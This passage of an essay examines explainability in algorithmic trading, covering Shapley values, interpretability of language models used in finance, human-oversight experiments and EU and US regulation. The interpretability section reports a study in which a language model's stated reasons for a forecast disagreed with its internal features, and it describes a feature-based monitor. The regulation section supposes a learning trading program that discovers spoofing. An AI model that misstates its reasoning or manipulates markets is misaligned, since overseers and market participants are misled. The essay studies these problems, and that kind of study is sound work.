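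The second method avoids impossible order books, but it can credit an input that the model ignores. If the weights were 0.5 and 0, it would still credit each input with 0.25. Bianchi's slides list zero credit for irrelevant inputs as a property of Shapley values, but only the first method has this property.

Grouping inputs is a good remedy when the quant knows which ones belong together. If the quant treats the pair as a single input called "imbalance", both methods give it 0.5. Grouping is easy with two versions of the same measurement, but much harder with hundreds of inputs from different sources that happen to rise and fall together.

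### Methods that disagree

Shapley values are also only one way of scoring inputs. A simpler way is to remove each input in turn and measure how far the forecast falls. In the network that forecasts 6 basis points, removing imbalance lowers the forecast by 5 and removing the trend lowers it by 4. These scores add up to 9, more than the forecast of 6, but they rank the inputs in the same order as the Shapley values do.

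Different methods can also rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a network multiplies the larger of two nearly identical imbalance inputs by 4 and adds the trend. If all three inputs equal 1, the forecast is 5. Removing either imbalance input alone changes nothing, because the other one takes its place. Removing the trend lowers the forecast to 4, so by this test only the trend matters. The Shapley values are 2 for each imbalance input and 1 for the trend, which ranks the trend last.

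Neither result is a mistake, since the methods answer different questions. But a quant who runs five methods and shows the committee only the most sensible-looking chart is acting much like one who tests a hundred strategies and shows only the best. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the number of strategies tested, but there is no equivalent for charts. Running several methods, as Bianchi recommends, is useful if the committee sees all the results, including those that disagree.

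### Which input mattered, and why it should keep working

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes how a model reached its output, and plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

Bianchi's own example shows how easily a faithful calculation can lead to a merely plausible explanation. A model forecasts that Stock X will return 1.6 per cent next month. The average forecast is 0.2 per cent, to which momentum adds 1.2 percentage points and low volatility adds 0.6, while the high price relative to earnings subtracts 0.4. The analyst can then tell the chief investment officer that the firm holds the stock mainly for momentum, and that the high valuation is "a known risk we're accepting".

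The arithmetic doesn't support the second part. The model forecasts a slightly lower return when a stock is expensive. It has not weighed up the danger that the price will collapse, and nobody decided to accept that danger. The first part may be wrong too, because the 1.2 for momentum could include half of an effect that appears only when volatility is low. (Whether business staff can read such a breakdown, and whether it improves their decisions, are separate questions.)

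Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026), in *The end of theory?*, interviewed 22 people in banks, investment firms and other financial institutions. Several said they had dealt with the explainability problem by using tools that explain a prediction after the model has made it. Svetlova and Arnoldi disagree that this deals with the problem, because the tools identify the factors behind an output without showing what causes what. One interviewee described a loan model whose explanation for a refusal is "length of employment". The applicant can't tell whether they have been in the job too long or not long enough, and has to imagine the reason.

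Part of the problem is how firms report the results. A Shapley value has a sign, so the lender could say whether the length of employment helped or hurt the application. A chart over many applicants would show whether long or short employment was the problem, but not why. In the interviews, people supplied the reason themselves afterwards. One said that people "can take whatever economic intuition story they want from the results".

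A trader most needs to know why a pattern exists when it is about to end. If a neural network found the index-fund pattern described earlier, its Shapley values would attribute its predictions to recent prices and trading volume, because those are its inputs. Index funds would not appear in the explanation, so the firm would get no warning that the pattern was about to end.

A firm wouldn't learn about index funds from a short regression on the same data either. On this point Bianchi is right that the dilemma is false, since choosing the simple model doesn't explain why the pattern exists. The simple model's advantage is that a quant can more easily predict what it will do next. A quant can check what a network forecasts from the data of an invented crash, but would have to repeat this for every crash anyone can think of. With a short linear formula, the quant can work out the response to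 all of them at once.

Firms can therefore keep the opaque model if they only want to know which inputs influenced past trades, but they still have to decide whether to keep it if they want to know how it will behave in new conditions.

### Reading a model's internals

Shapley values and surrogates explain a network using only its inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is an attempt to work out what the parts inside the network do. Researchers developed most of its methods on language models, which trading firms use to read news and company reports.

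A language model stores many concepts in overlapping patterns across the same few thousand numbers, so no single number has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites these numbers as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry, called an internal feature, should stand for one concept. Researchers can see which features are active as the model reads a text. They can also turn a feature up or down, which is called steering, to see whether the output changes as expected.

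Tatsat and Shater tested these methods on small open models in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025). Both are quants at Barclays, though the views in the paper are their own. The paper appeared ten months after *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024), on applications in financial services, though they believed theirs was the first use of mechanistic interpretability in finance.

In one experiment, Tatsat and Shater asked Google's Gemma-2B to rate sentences about companies on a five-step scale from very positive to very negative. People had already rated the same sentences by what they implied for a company's financial health or its ability to repay debt. When they amplified an internal feature for credit risk, the number of sentences the model correctly labelled "very positive" rose from 654 to 953. Steering the model this way was clearly useful, but their prompt hadn't told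 the model that the ratings were about financial health and debt, and they didn't test whether saying so would have worked just as well.

They also used a decision tree on Gemma's internal features to predict whether share prices would rise or fall after a headline. They report that the most important features included financial terms, ticker symbols and place names. They call these features intuitive, but it is hard to see why a place name should move a share price. The text gives no accuracy score, so there is no way to tell whether the tree found a pattern or noise.

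A third experiment used the internal features to monitor answers. If finance-related features made up less than 20 per cent of the activity behind an answer, the system looked up official documents before replying. Tatsat and Shater demonstrated this on one question about filing deadlines and chose the 20 per cent threshold for illustration.

They acknowledge that financial firms haven't widely adopted these methods, that nobody can trace the circuits of very large models by hand, and that there are no agreed right answers to check an interpretation against. Risk.net later published *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) as a technical paper in September, and in October the two spoke to Cesa and Cardona Castellanos about their method for monitoring AI (*Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, 2026). None of this shows that Barclays relies on the method for live trading.

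### A readable model that forecast better

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for Bianchi's claim. They took a larger Gemma model with 131,072 internal features and picked out 7,278 that responded to 46 economic topics, such as monetary policy and risk aversion. They used these features to predict share returns from company news. The resulting portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 5.22, against 3.67 for one that used the model's ordinary internal numbers, which people can't interpret.

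The ratio may have risen because the readable list is longer than the few thousand numbers it replaced, since longer lists of inputs can forecast better whether or not anyone can read them. The fairer comparison is with a portfolio that used only the 50 most predictive internal features, whose ratio was 3.84, about the same as the unreadable version's. Gemma may also have learned during training how some of these companies fared later, which would inflate the results of all the portfolios. Even so, a tie would mean that making the inputs readable did not lower the ratio.

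Chen and colleagues also compared the model's stated reasons with the internal features that had most influenced its answer, and found a "stark disconnect". They once asked the model to forecast the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from news during the 2008 financial crisis. Professional forecasters predicted a fall, but the model predicted a rise. Its explanation was that investors were fleeing to safety, but the rate normally falls when investors rush into Treasury bills, so the stated reason implied a fall.

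When the researchers amplified an internal feature linked to central-bank bond buying, the model predicted a fall in the rate, and its output mentioned the central bank's response. This shows that the feature influences the forecast, but not that a trader in 2008 could have used it, because the researchers already knew that the rate had fallen.

Their measure of influence is an approximation too. It multiplies how active a feature is by how sensitive the answer is to it. For the two-input network from earlier, if the combination effect grows with the product of the inputs, this method scores imbalance at 5 and trend at 4, which again add up to 9 for a forecast of 6. When the stated reasons and the scan disagree, at least one is wrong, and it may be the scan. Steering is a better check because it changes the model and measures the result.

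Chen and colleagues used steering to show that instructions in a prompt have side effects. They offered the model two projects with identical risk, one of them worth more. However far they turned up the feature for risk aversion, the model chose the better project. When they instead prompted it to be more and more risk-averse, it eventually switched to the worse one.

### An explanation that was too good

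Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, examined a network trained on market data instead of text. The data included about 21 years of daily data on 50 large US companies, plus economic figures. In an earlier version of the work, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the network and found that the network's internal features identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect score of 1.00.

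Roy and colleagues then checked how the result had come about. A separate statistical model had labelled each day as rising, falling or sideways, partly from three figures that were also inputs to the network. The network had also received extra training in recognising those labels. When the researchers removed both problems and tightened the other tests, the score fell to 0.398. A plain logistic regression on the raw inputs scored 0.435, and a sparse autoencoder trained on an untrained network with random weights scored 0.364.

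Fixing either problem alone would have lowered the score from perfect to about 0.40. The researchers had originally reported five findings about how the network represents markets, all of which passed the usual checks but failed the stricter ones. A small group of internal features did hold up, and these moved with outside measures of market stress that the network had never been given.

The comparison with an untrained network takes little compute, and firms could also use it to check other kinds of explanation. If a Shapley chart for a network with random weights looks as sensible as the chart for the trained network, the charts look sensible because of the inputs, not because of anything the network learned.

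All of these methods need access to a model's internal numbers. A firm has that access if it builds its own network or runs an open model such as Gemma. A firm that rents a closed model from an AI company usually receives only the output, so it has to rely on the model's own explanation of that output.

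## Whether understanding a model helps people intervene on it

Traders say they want to understand a model so that they can step in when it goes wrong. To do that, someone has to notice that the model is operating outside the conditions it learned from, find the cause, and choose a remedy, such as dropping an input, cutting the size of trades, retraining the model or switching it off.

Much of the work of intervening on a trading model doesn't require understanding it. A computer can check whether each input falls within its range in the training data without any information about how the model uses that input. A trader needs only limits on positions and losses to decide when to cut positions or stop a strategy. Understanding should help most with finding the cause of a problem, and with repairing one part of a model while the rest keeps trading.

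When a pattern ends but the inputs still look normal, as in the index-fund example, staff cannot detect the change from the model, even if it is readable. They have to learn of it from the trading results or the news.

### A frozen price feed

Suppose a model forecasts how far a share will move in the next ten seconds, in basis points. One of its five inputs is the gap between the share price implied by index futures and the actual share price. Index futures are contracts whose price follows the whole market and often moves shortly before individual shares do. The gap normally stays within 5 basis points of zero.

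The futures feed then freezes, and the firm's computers keep reading the last price they received. Over the next ten minutes the market falls 40 basis points and the share falls with it, so the gap appears to be 40 basis points when it is about zero. A linear regression would produce this forecast.

| Input | Reading | Weight | Adds to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures gap | +40 | 0.3 | +12.0 |
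| Order imbalance | −0.5 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Share's recent trend | −4 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Sector's recent trend | −3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Buyers minus sellers in recent trades | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| **Forecast** | | | **+9.6** |

The model buys in a falling market. With the correct gap of zero, the forecast would have been −2.4 and the model would have sold.

Staff who use the regression can find the suspect input in seconds, because it adds 12 points while the other four inputs subtract. They can't tell from this breakdown that the reading is false, since a real gap of 40 would also add 12 points. Somebody still has to check the futures price to see that it hasn't changed for ten minutes.

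The repair is also quick. Setting the gap to zero gives a forecast of −2.4. A quant can do a little better by estimating the gap from the other inputs. Suppose only the sector's trend helps predict the gap, and the gap is typically 0.5 higher for each point the sector has risen. The weight on the sector's trend then becomes 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the forecast becomes −2.85. Fitting the regression to the same data without the gap would give exactly this weight, so the quant doesn't need to retrain the model.

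A neural network trained on the same data, which contains no gap of 40, would give a forecast that depends on how it happens to extrapolate. It might forecast a rise of 3 basis points, which wouldn't look unusual on a screen. Shapley values would probably still rank the gap first, at perhaps +5, with the other four inputs adding up to −2. Staff would suspect the same input as with the regression, but minutes later. Shapley values would also assign part of the gap's effect to any correct input that the network combines with it.

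Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, object that explanations of single predictions leave out the earlier choices and quality checks that determine whether those predictions deserve trust. A simple check of this kind, that the futures price has changed in the last minute, would have caught the frozen feed with either model before most of the damage.

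The network is harder to repair than the regression. The quant can set the missing input to zero, but no simple formula adjusts the other weights to compensate, so the quant has to retrain the network without that input. A firm can do this in advance and keep a spare network for each data feed, which is manageable because a model with a thousand inputs may have only a dozen feeds. But the spares cover only the failures the firm anticipated, while the regression's formula also works for unexpected ones.

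A third desk might have no explanation of its model, only a position limit of $10 million and a loss limit of $25,000 a day. Once the model has bought its full $10 million, a further fall of 25 basis points triggers the loss limit and the strategy stops. If the strategy normally earns $5,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $10,000, its Sharpe ratio is about 8, and it would lose $25,000 in a day through bad luck alone about once in three years. Staff can be fairly sure that something has broken, but they don't know what. They can only keep the strategy off while they look, which costs $5,000 a day in lost profit.

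A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the same daily standard deviation would lose $25,000 by chance more than once a year, so its staff would learn very little from hitting the limit. A loss limit also does nothing if the market stays flat while the feed is frozen. The gap would stay near zero, the model would trade on its other four inputs, and the firm would just earn less.

### Whether readable models help people catch mistakes

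In the example, staff with the regression noticed the odd contribution because they were looking for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do this in practice in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw the regression's weights and others saw only its forecasts. The model used either two inputs or eight, but its forecasts for the test apartments were almost always the same, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

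People who saw the two-input model's weights were best at predicting its forecasts. They were no more likely to follow those forecasts on ordinary apartments, even though everyone would have done better on average by copying them than by adjusting them.

The researchers then showed all participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't adjust for the number of bedrooms, so its forecast was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to match the rest of the United States.

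In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before they saw the model, and the difference between readable and opaque models disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved people's estimates and again removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

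A trading firm could act on this with little effort by having a program flag unusual inputs. The program would have to check combinations as well as single inputs, because one bedroom and three bathrooms are each ordinary but unusual together. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect such cases. The second model could be as opaque as the first, since it only has to flag them.

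Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested a situation closer to the broken feed. They asked 200 people whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000, and gave them advice from a model that was normally 98 per cent accurate. They altered some of the model's input data so that half of its advice was wrong. About half of the participants also saw Shapley values for each piece of advice.

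Over twelve cars, participants switched from a correct answer to wrong advice about once on average, and from a wrong answer to correct advice 0.6 times. People who rated the model as more transparent followed both good and bad advice more often. But they gave the ratings after the task, and people who had followed the advice may have been more inclined to say they understood the model. The comparison between people who saw the explanations and people who didn't is more reliable. The correlation between seeing the explanations and following wrong advice was only 0.1, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The experiment provides no evidence that Shapley values helped people reject bad advice, and only weak evidence that they did harm.

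The form of the explanation may matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared three kinds of explanation with none. One scored how much each input mattered. The other two were counterfactuals, which describe how the inputs would have to change for the model to give a different output, either as a single value or as a range. Only the counterfactuals given as ranges significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and their demonstrated trust in it.

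With the frozen feed, a range would show that the regression forecasts a rise when the gap is above 8 and a fall when it is below 8. A trader could then see that the whole decision depends on one number being right.

### Permission to adjust the forecast

Some traders may want control over a model more than they want to understand it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested how much control people need before they will use an imperfect model. In a university laboratory, 288 people estimated how well high-school students had done on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could rely on a statistical model, but the researchers told them its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

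When participants had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and only their own, 32 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it. When they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, 73 per cent did. The people who could make changes also made smaller errors, because fewer had rejected the model.

Once people could adjust a model, the amount they could adjust it by hardly affected whether they chose it. In a second study, with 816 people online, 47 per cent chose a model they couldn't adjust, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust it by 5 or 10 percentiles and 68 per cent when they could adjust it by 2.

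Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a readable model. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time, with help from a generalized additive model. Half saw the model's curves, which showed how each input affected the forecast. Letting people adjust the forecast by up to 50 bikes raised the share who chose the model from 51 to 74 per cent. The share was 64 per cent among people who saw the curves and 60 per cent among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

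Participants who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bikes against 116, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect this small, so readability may have a small benefit that they missed. Both groups did much worse than the model, whose average error was about 80. Still, 68 participants beat the model, and all but one had seen its forecasts, so some adjustments may have been useful. Each participant made only 20 forecasts, though, so some of the 68 were probably lucky.

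Dietvorst's participants seem to have wanted a say in the forecast even if it made little difference, since an adjustment of 2 percentiles can't do much for a model that is off by 17.5. If traders are similar, some might accept an opaque model as long as they could trim its positions slightly, which might cost the firm very little. Even if that much control persuaded traders to use the model, it wouldn't protect the firm from a frozen data feed, because a trader who can change a forecast by only 2 basis points can't correct an error of 12.

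### Bad forecasts that don't lose money

A trader who finds a fault in a model still has to decide whether to act on it. *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (Deza, Travers and colleagues, 2021) showed that a worse forecast doesn't always mean a worse trade. The researchers built a neural network that predicted the daily price moves of eight randomly chosen S&P 500 companies from Twitter messages. Their simplest strategy bought a share at the opening price and sold it at the close whenever the network forecast a rise.

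Deza and colleagues then looked for inputs that would distort the network's forecast. At each step they calculated which input the forecast was most sensitive to and moved that input slightly to increase the distortion. They kept every input within its historical range, so a simple range check would not have detected the changes.

The forecasts became less accurate in almost every case reported in detail, but some trading results improved while others worsened. One strategy for BorgWarner, a car-parts maker, went from a gain of 4.3 per cent to a loss of 4.6 per cent. A stricter strategy for the software company Autodesk raised its gain from 2.2 to 10.3 per cent, even though its forecasts were worse.

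The rule that turns forecasts into orders explains this. If the rule is to buy whenever the forecast is above zero, lowering a forecast from 4 per cent to 2 per cent doesn't change the purchase. Lowering it below zero cancels the purchase, which helps if the share was about to fall. When Deza and colleagues pushed up the forecasts for Charter Communications, a cable company, the strategy traded on 75 per cent of days instead of 40 per cent, and its average return per trade fell from 0.32 to 0.17 per cent. Multiplying trading frequency by average return shows that the total return before trading costs barely changed.

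The test data covered fewer than 120 days, and the stricter strategy sometimes traded on fewer than ten of them, so the size of these gains and losses means little, but the point about the order rule doesn't depend on it. Staff who judge a fault by the forecast alone may stop a strategy that is still making money, or leave a losing one running because its forecasts look only slightly off.

Tests like these also let a firm prepare for a broken feed without understanding the network. It can freeze each feed in a simulation and record what the whole system buys, sells and loses. Feeds fail in only a few common ways, such as stopping, arriving late, sending zeros or switching units. Testing these four failures on a dozen feeds takes 48 tests, which a computer could run overnight. Market crashes take too many forms to list.

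### Whether specialists do better

Participants in most of these experiments had known the model for a few minutes and had no stake in it beyond a small bonus. The results arguably have little bearing on a quant who spent months building a trading model and so knows its inputs, its past failures and the market it trades in.

Some evidence for this reply comes from the apartment experiments themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their model's weights, saw that it priced extra bathrooms too high, and so found in advance the apartment it would misprice. They write that this would have been harder with an opaque model. The people who used the readable model overlooked the same weakness, even though it was in front of them.

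*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of research on forecasting software, reports that people don't always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst. In case studies, company managers identified and corrected poor statistical forecasts. When a data feed breaks, a trader likewise needs to reject a very bad forecast rather than improve a fairly good one.

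Other professionals did worse when they could understand the model. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment with employees at a fashion company who decide how many products to send to each shop. According to Brown's article *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. For half of the decisions, employees got advice from a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, and for the rest they got it from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays.

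The employees overruled the simple average more often, so the shops ran out of stock more often and sold less. In interviews, employees described making up stories about why the average gave a number, and then rejecting the number because of the story. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting".

The employees knew that respected coworkers had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and DeStefano and colleagues think this made the employees more willing to trust it. The result could therefore be partly due to who built the model. But the study shows that professional experience doesn't prevent people from overruling a readable model too often.

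Specialists may also have reasons to step in that have nothing to do with the model. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) sets out a theory in which skilled workers sometimes know better than the algorithm, so overruling it makes a worker look skilled. Less skilled workers then overrule it too, even when their own information is worse. A worker who never overrules the algorithm may struggle to justify keeping the job. The paper also cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. A trader whose bonus depends on improving on the model's results is in a similar position, and a readable model would make it easier to find a reason for each intervention.

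A quant who built the model is probably like the researchers who designed the apartment test, and a trader who was given it is probably like the Tapestry employees. If so, a readable model is most useful to the quant, before it trades or after somebody has stopped it. During trading, automatic checks and limits are likely to do better than a person reading contributions on a screen.

Recent finance research has not settled whether understanding a model helps people intervene on it. Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2026) found that end-users of financial AI prefer short visual explanations, such as a few decision rules, while compliance officers and developers often want fuller technical detail. That fits a division of labour in which traders need a quick warning and developers have to find the fault, but the finding is about preferences and doesn't show whether explanations help people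 catch faults. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) likewise studies how finance professionals rank explainability against their other needs. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues tested explanations on stock-trading decisions, but with non-experts.

People may also fail to ask for an explanation when it would help them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans, using an AI's predictions of who would default. Participants undervalued explanations even when these gave them new information and made their decisions more accurate. In another part of the study, participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions but avoided explanations that might reveal the AI was penalising women or non-white borrowers.

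None of these studies gave professional traders a faulty model and timed how long they took to find the fault. A trading firm could run this test by freezing a data feed in a simulation without warning its traders, once with a readable model and once with an opaque one.

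## Defending a model to risk managers, investors and supervisors

Explanations also serve people who never work with the model but approve it, invest in it or monitor its orders. An explanation helps someone understand a model if it lets them better predict what the model will do or work out why it went wrong. It justifies the model if it gives another person a good enough reason to accept it.

A firm can understand how a model works and still be unable to justify using it. Suppose a trading program learns by trial and error to place large buy orders, wait for other firms' algorithms to push the price up, sell to them and cancel the buy orders. A quant who studies the program's records can describe this strategy and predict when the program will use it next. But the strategy is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, so the quant's explanation is a reason to switch the program off.

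A firm can also justify a model that nobody understands. A quant might show the risk manager six months of live results from a neural network, how it performed in simulations of broken data feeds, and a loss limit that would stop it within a day. These are good reasons to approve the network, even though they don't explain how it forecasts.

Justifications can also be false. If a quant says that the network "buys on good news", the risk manager may accept this without being able to check it. A plausible explanation persuades people as well as a faithful one, at least until the model's behavior contradicts it.

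### What finance professionals put first

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur studied how much people in finance care about explanations compared with other things they want from AI. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, they interviewed 20 people for 30 to 60 minutes each between April and November 2025. They asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance with rules, cost and speed, and then to defend their ranking.

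The researchers concluded that a system must first be accurate and compliant. Interviewees saw little point in one that gives wrong answers or breaks the rules, however clear its explanations. How easy the system is to understand then determines whether colleagues adopt it. Cost and speed mostly limit what a firm can build, although speed matters more once staff use a system every day. A project manager warned that if a tool took an hour to answer, people "would rather type".

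The rankings are hard to interpret, and the researchers did not analyse them statistically. Some people put compliance low because they took it for granted. One put it last because the prototype already restricted the information it gave out. Another treated accuracy as a "solved problem" because the bank allowed only stable, predictable models. A low rank could therefore mean that a quality is unimportant or that the firm already has it, so the reasons people gave are better evidence than the order.

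A developer at a bank in Asia said their team had built an opaque model to choose which customers to pre-approve for credit. It used unusual inputs such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app and used cash machines. The team showed its business colleagues plots of the Shapley values, but "the business would not understand it," the developer said. "They were so used to the regression coefficients."

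A regression coefficient is one number that holds for every customer. If the coefficient on app logins is 0.02, ten more logins always add 0.2 to the score. In an opaque model, ten more logins might raise one customer's score and lower another's, so a Shapley plot shows a cloud of points for each input instead of the single number the colleagues were asking for.

The developer sorted the inputs by hand into three groups: linear (more of the input raises the score), inverse (more of it lowers the score) and complex. The bank went on to use the model, and its credit card customer base grew by 40 per cent. The labels may have been enough to justify the model, but they did little to help anyone understand it, especially where it differed most from a regression. A regression can also represent a steady rise or fall, and "complex" meant only that the pattern was neither.

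Another interviewee used language models to turn Shapley values into ordinary prose, which may misreport the values even if the values describe the model correctly. A third said that staff have to keep checking such text by hand.

These interviews are weak evidence about trading. The sample is mostly European, and ten of the 20 interviewees worked at commercial banks, four of them at the same one. The others came from AI vendors, consultancies, development banks and an electronic money issuer. None worked at a hedge fund or a proprietary trading firm, and most of their examples concern credit, financial crime or internal search tools. Two project managers at one bank said that European banking authorities don't allow opaque models in decision-making, but trading firms in the Netherlands use neural networks under supervision. Customers who are refused a loan may also demand a reason, but sellers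 aren't entitled to one when a firm declines to buy their shares.

### What a trading firm must be able to show

The main EU rules for trading firms, the European Commission's RTS 6, mostly concern control. Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it away from its live systems to establish that it doesn't behave in an unintended way, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off. Once the algorithm is trading, the firm must monitor it in real time and be able to withdraw some or all of its orders immediately ("kill functionality"). To do this, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is behind every order, but it doesn't have to know why the algorithm sent it.

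The firm must also record every material change to its trading software, including when it happened, who made it and who approved it. These records would help an investigator after an incident even if the model were opaque, for instance by showing that someone had retrained the model the night before.

The yearly self-assessment comes closer to requiring a firm to understand its algorithms. The firm reviews its algorithms, approval procedures, business continuity plans and overall compliance, and internal audit checks the resulting report. The introduction to RTS 6 describes the purpose as a "full understanding" of the trading systems and algorithms, including any that the firm bought. Nobody fully understands a network with a million weights, at least if that means knowing what each one does. But introductions to EU regulations don't create duties on their own, and the binding article on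 compliance staff requires only "a general understanding".

In 2023 the AFM published what it called an illustrative list of RTS 6 articles that poor explainability might affect. The table summarises the AFM's reasoning.

| Article | What the firm must do | Difficulty with an opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1) | Give compliance staff a general understanding of the algorithms | Staff need to know some machine learning, including what changes when a network replaces a regression |
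| 3(4) | Employ risk and compliance staff who can challenge traders | Staff who don't know the limits of explainability can't question the developers about them |
| 5(4) | Make sure the algorithm doesn't behave in an unintended way | Nobody can work out its behaviour by studying the model |
| 7(1) | Test it separately from live trading | Tests have to replace reading, so the firm needs many more of them |
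| 13 | Run automatic surveillance for market manipulation | Surveillance finds bad conduct only after it has happened |

The AFM's concern about testing applies to large regressions as well as to networks, because their features and the relationships between them can also be too complex for a person to understand. If studying the model doesn't reveal how it will trade, the firm has to simulate many conditions and observe the orders. Ten market conditions, such as volatility and trading volume, with three levels each make 59,049 combinations. At a minute each, one computer would need 41 days, and a thousand computers would need about an hour. Making the simulations realistic is harder, because other firms' algorithms react to a new algorithm's orders, and a replay of past data leaves those reactions out.

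### Why did the firm send that order?

The Dutch firms that wanted supervisors to judge them by their orders also told the AFM that their surveillance systems would catch bad behaviour immediately. The AFM replied that surveillance after the fact doesn't relieve a firm of its duty to make sure beforehand that its algorithm behaves properly. It also expects firms to be able to explain why they sent their orders.

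How hard it is to explain a trade depends on what counts as an explanation. Suppose an algorithm buys 400 shares. Its log shows that the model forecast a rise of 0.9 cents, that trading would cost 0.6 cents, and that the programmers' rule is to buy whenever the forecast exceeds the cost. This explains the order, and the firm can give the same kind of explanation for any model whose forecasts feed a hand-written rule. But it doesn't explain why the model forecast 0.9 cents, and if the model is opaque, the firm may not be able to say.

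An explanation of how the forecasts led to the orders is often enough for the supervisor. The AFM wants an explanation when an algorithm seems to have caused disorder, to tell whether the trading was legitimate. If the algorithm placed and cancelled 500 buy orders in a minute, the log could show that the forecast kept crossing the threshold and that the rule cancelled an order each time. That would be poor design, but not an attempt to mislead anyone. This defence isn't available with reinforcement learning, because no hand-written rule separates the forecast from the order. If such a program cancelled 500 orders, the firm would have to look inside the model, or at a long record of its behaviour, to find out whether it profits from misleading others.

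The firms' view also has support among regulators. The AFM quotes a 2020 paper by Lily Bailey and Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They suggested that supervisors could look less at how a model reaches its predictions and more at its behaviour, for example through stress tests designed to make it fail. A supervisor who did this would still need firms to explain incidents, but would rely less on what firms write about their models beforehand.

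### ESMA's step from understanding to explaining

RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but ESMA (2026) applied the existing articles to AI in a February briefing. The articles require compliance staff to have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

That conclusion goes further than the rule. A compliance officer can have a general understanding of how the algorithm operates by knowing what data a network uses, what it forecasts, how the forecast becomes an order and which limits apply, even if no one can explain an individual forecast. A firm could accept the rule and dispute the conclusion, since the briefing isn't binding and firms don't have to give reasons for departing from it.

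In practice, firms will probably follow ESMA's guidance. ESMA told national supervisors to check how firms deal with AI in their self-assessments, which should go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether the firm thinks it complies with each. In *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the law firm Macfarlanes advises clients to address AI specifically in the self-assessment and to make sure compliance staff understand how it affects decisions. It also says firms should take the risks of neural networks and reinforcement learning into account when they set limits on orders.

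The Dutch supervisor, the AFM, went further than ESMA's advice. In April 2026 it announced that it would build the recommendations into its supervision, including its request for validation reports in the third quarter. The same month, it wrote in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that firms are fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex the technology. It wants to set predictable, proportionate expectations for well-governed models and examine opaque or high-risk ones more closely, which it says should create the right incentives.

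If the AFM carries this out, an opaque model will cost more to defend even when it behaves perfectly. Suppose the extra tests, documents and meetings require two employees and cost $500,000 a year in total. A high-frequency firm that earns $5 million a year more from the opaque model would pay this, but a small firm that earns an extra $300,000 would go back to the regression. Because this kind of supervision works like a fixed fee, it discourages small firms much more than large ones from using opaque models.

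The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for AI-based trading for now. ESMA notes that the Act doesn't class such trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year.

### The new American guidance

In the United States, the best-known guidance on models was SR 11-7, issued for banks in 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank should subject its models to "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent of the model's developers and influential enough to force changes.

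Under the new guidance, validators may examine a model's theory when they assess whether it is sound, but for some models the agencies consider it more practical to use interpretability measures or to compare the model with others. A bank could therefore defend a neural network by showing that it tracks a trusted regression in normal markets and beats it in other conditions, without explaining any of its forecasts. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

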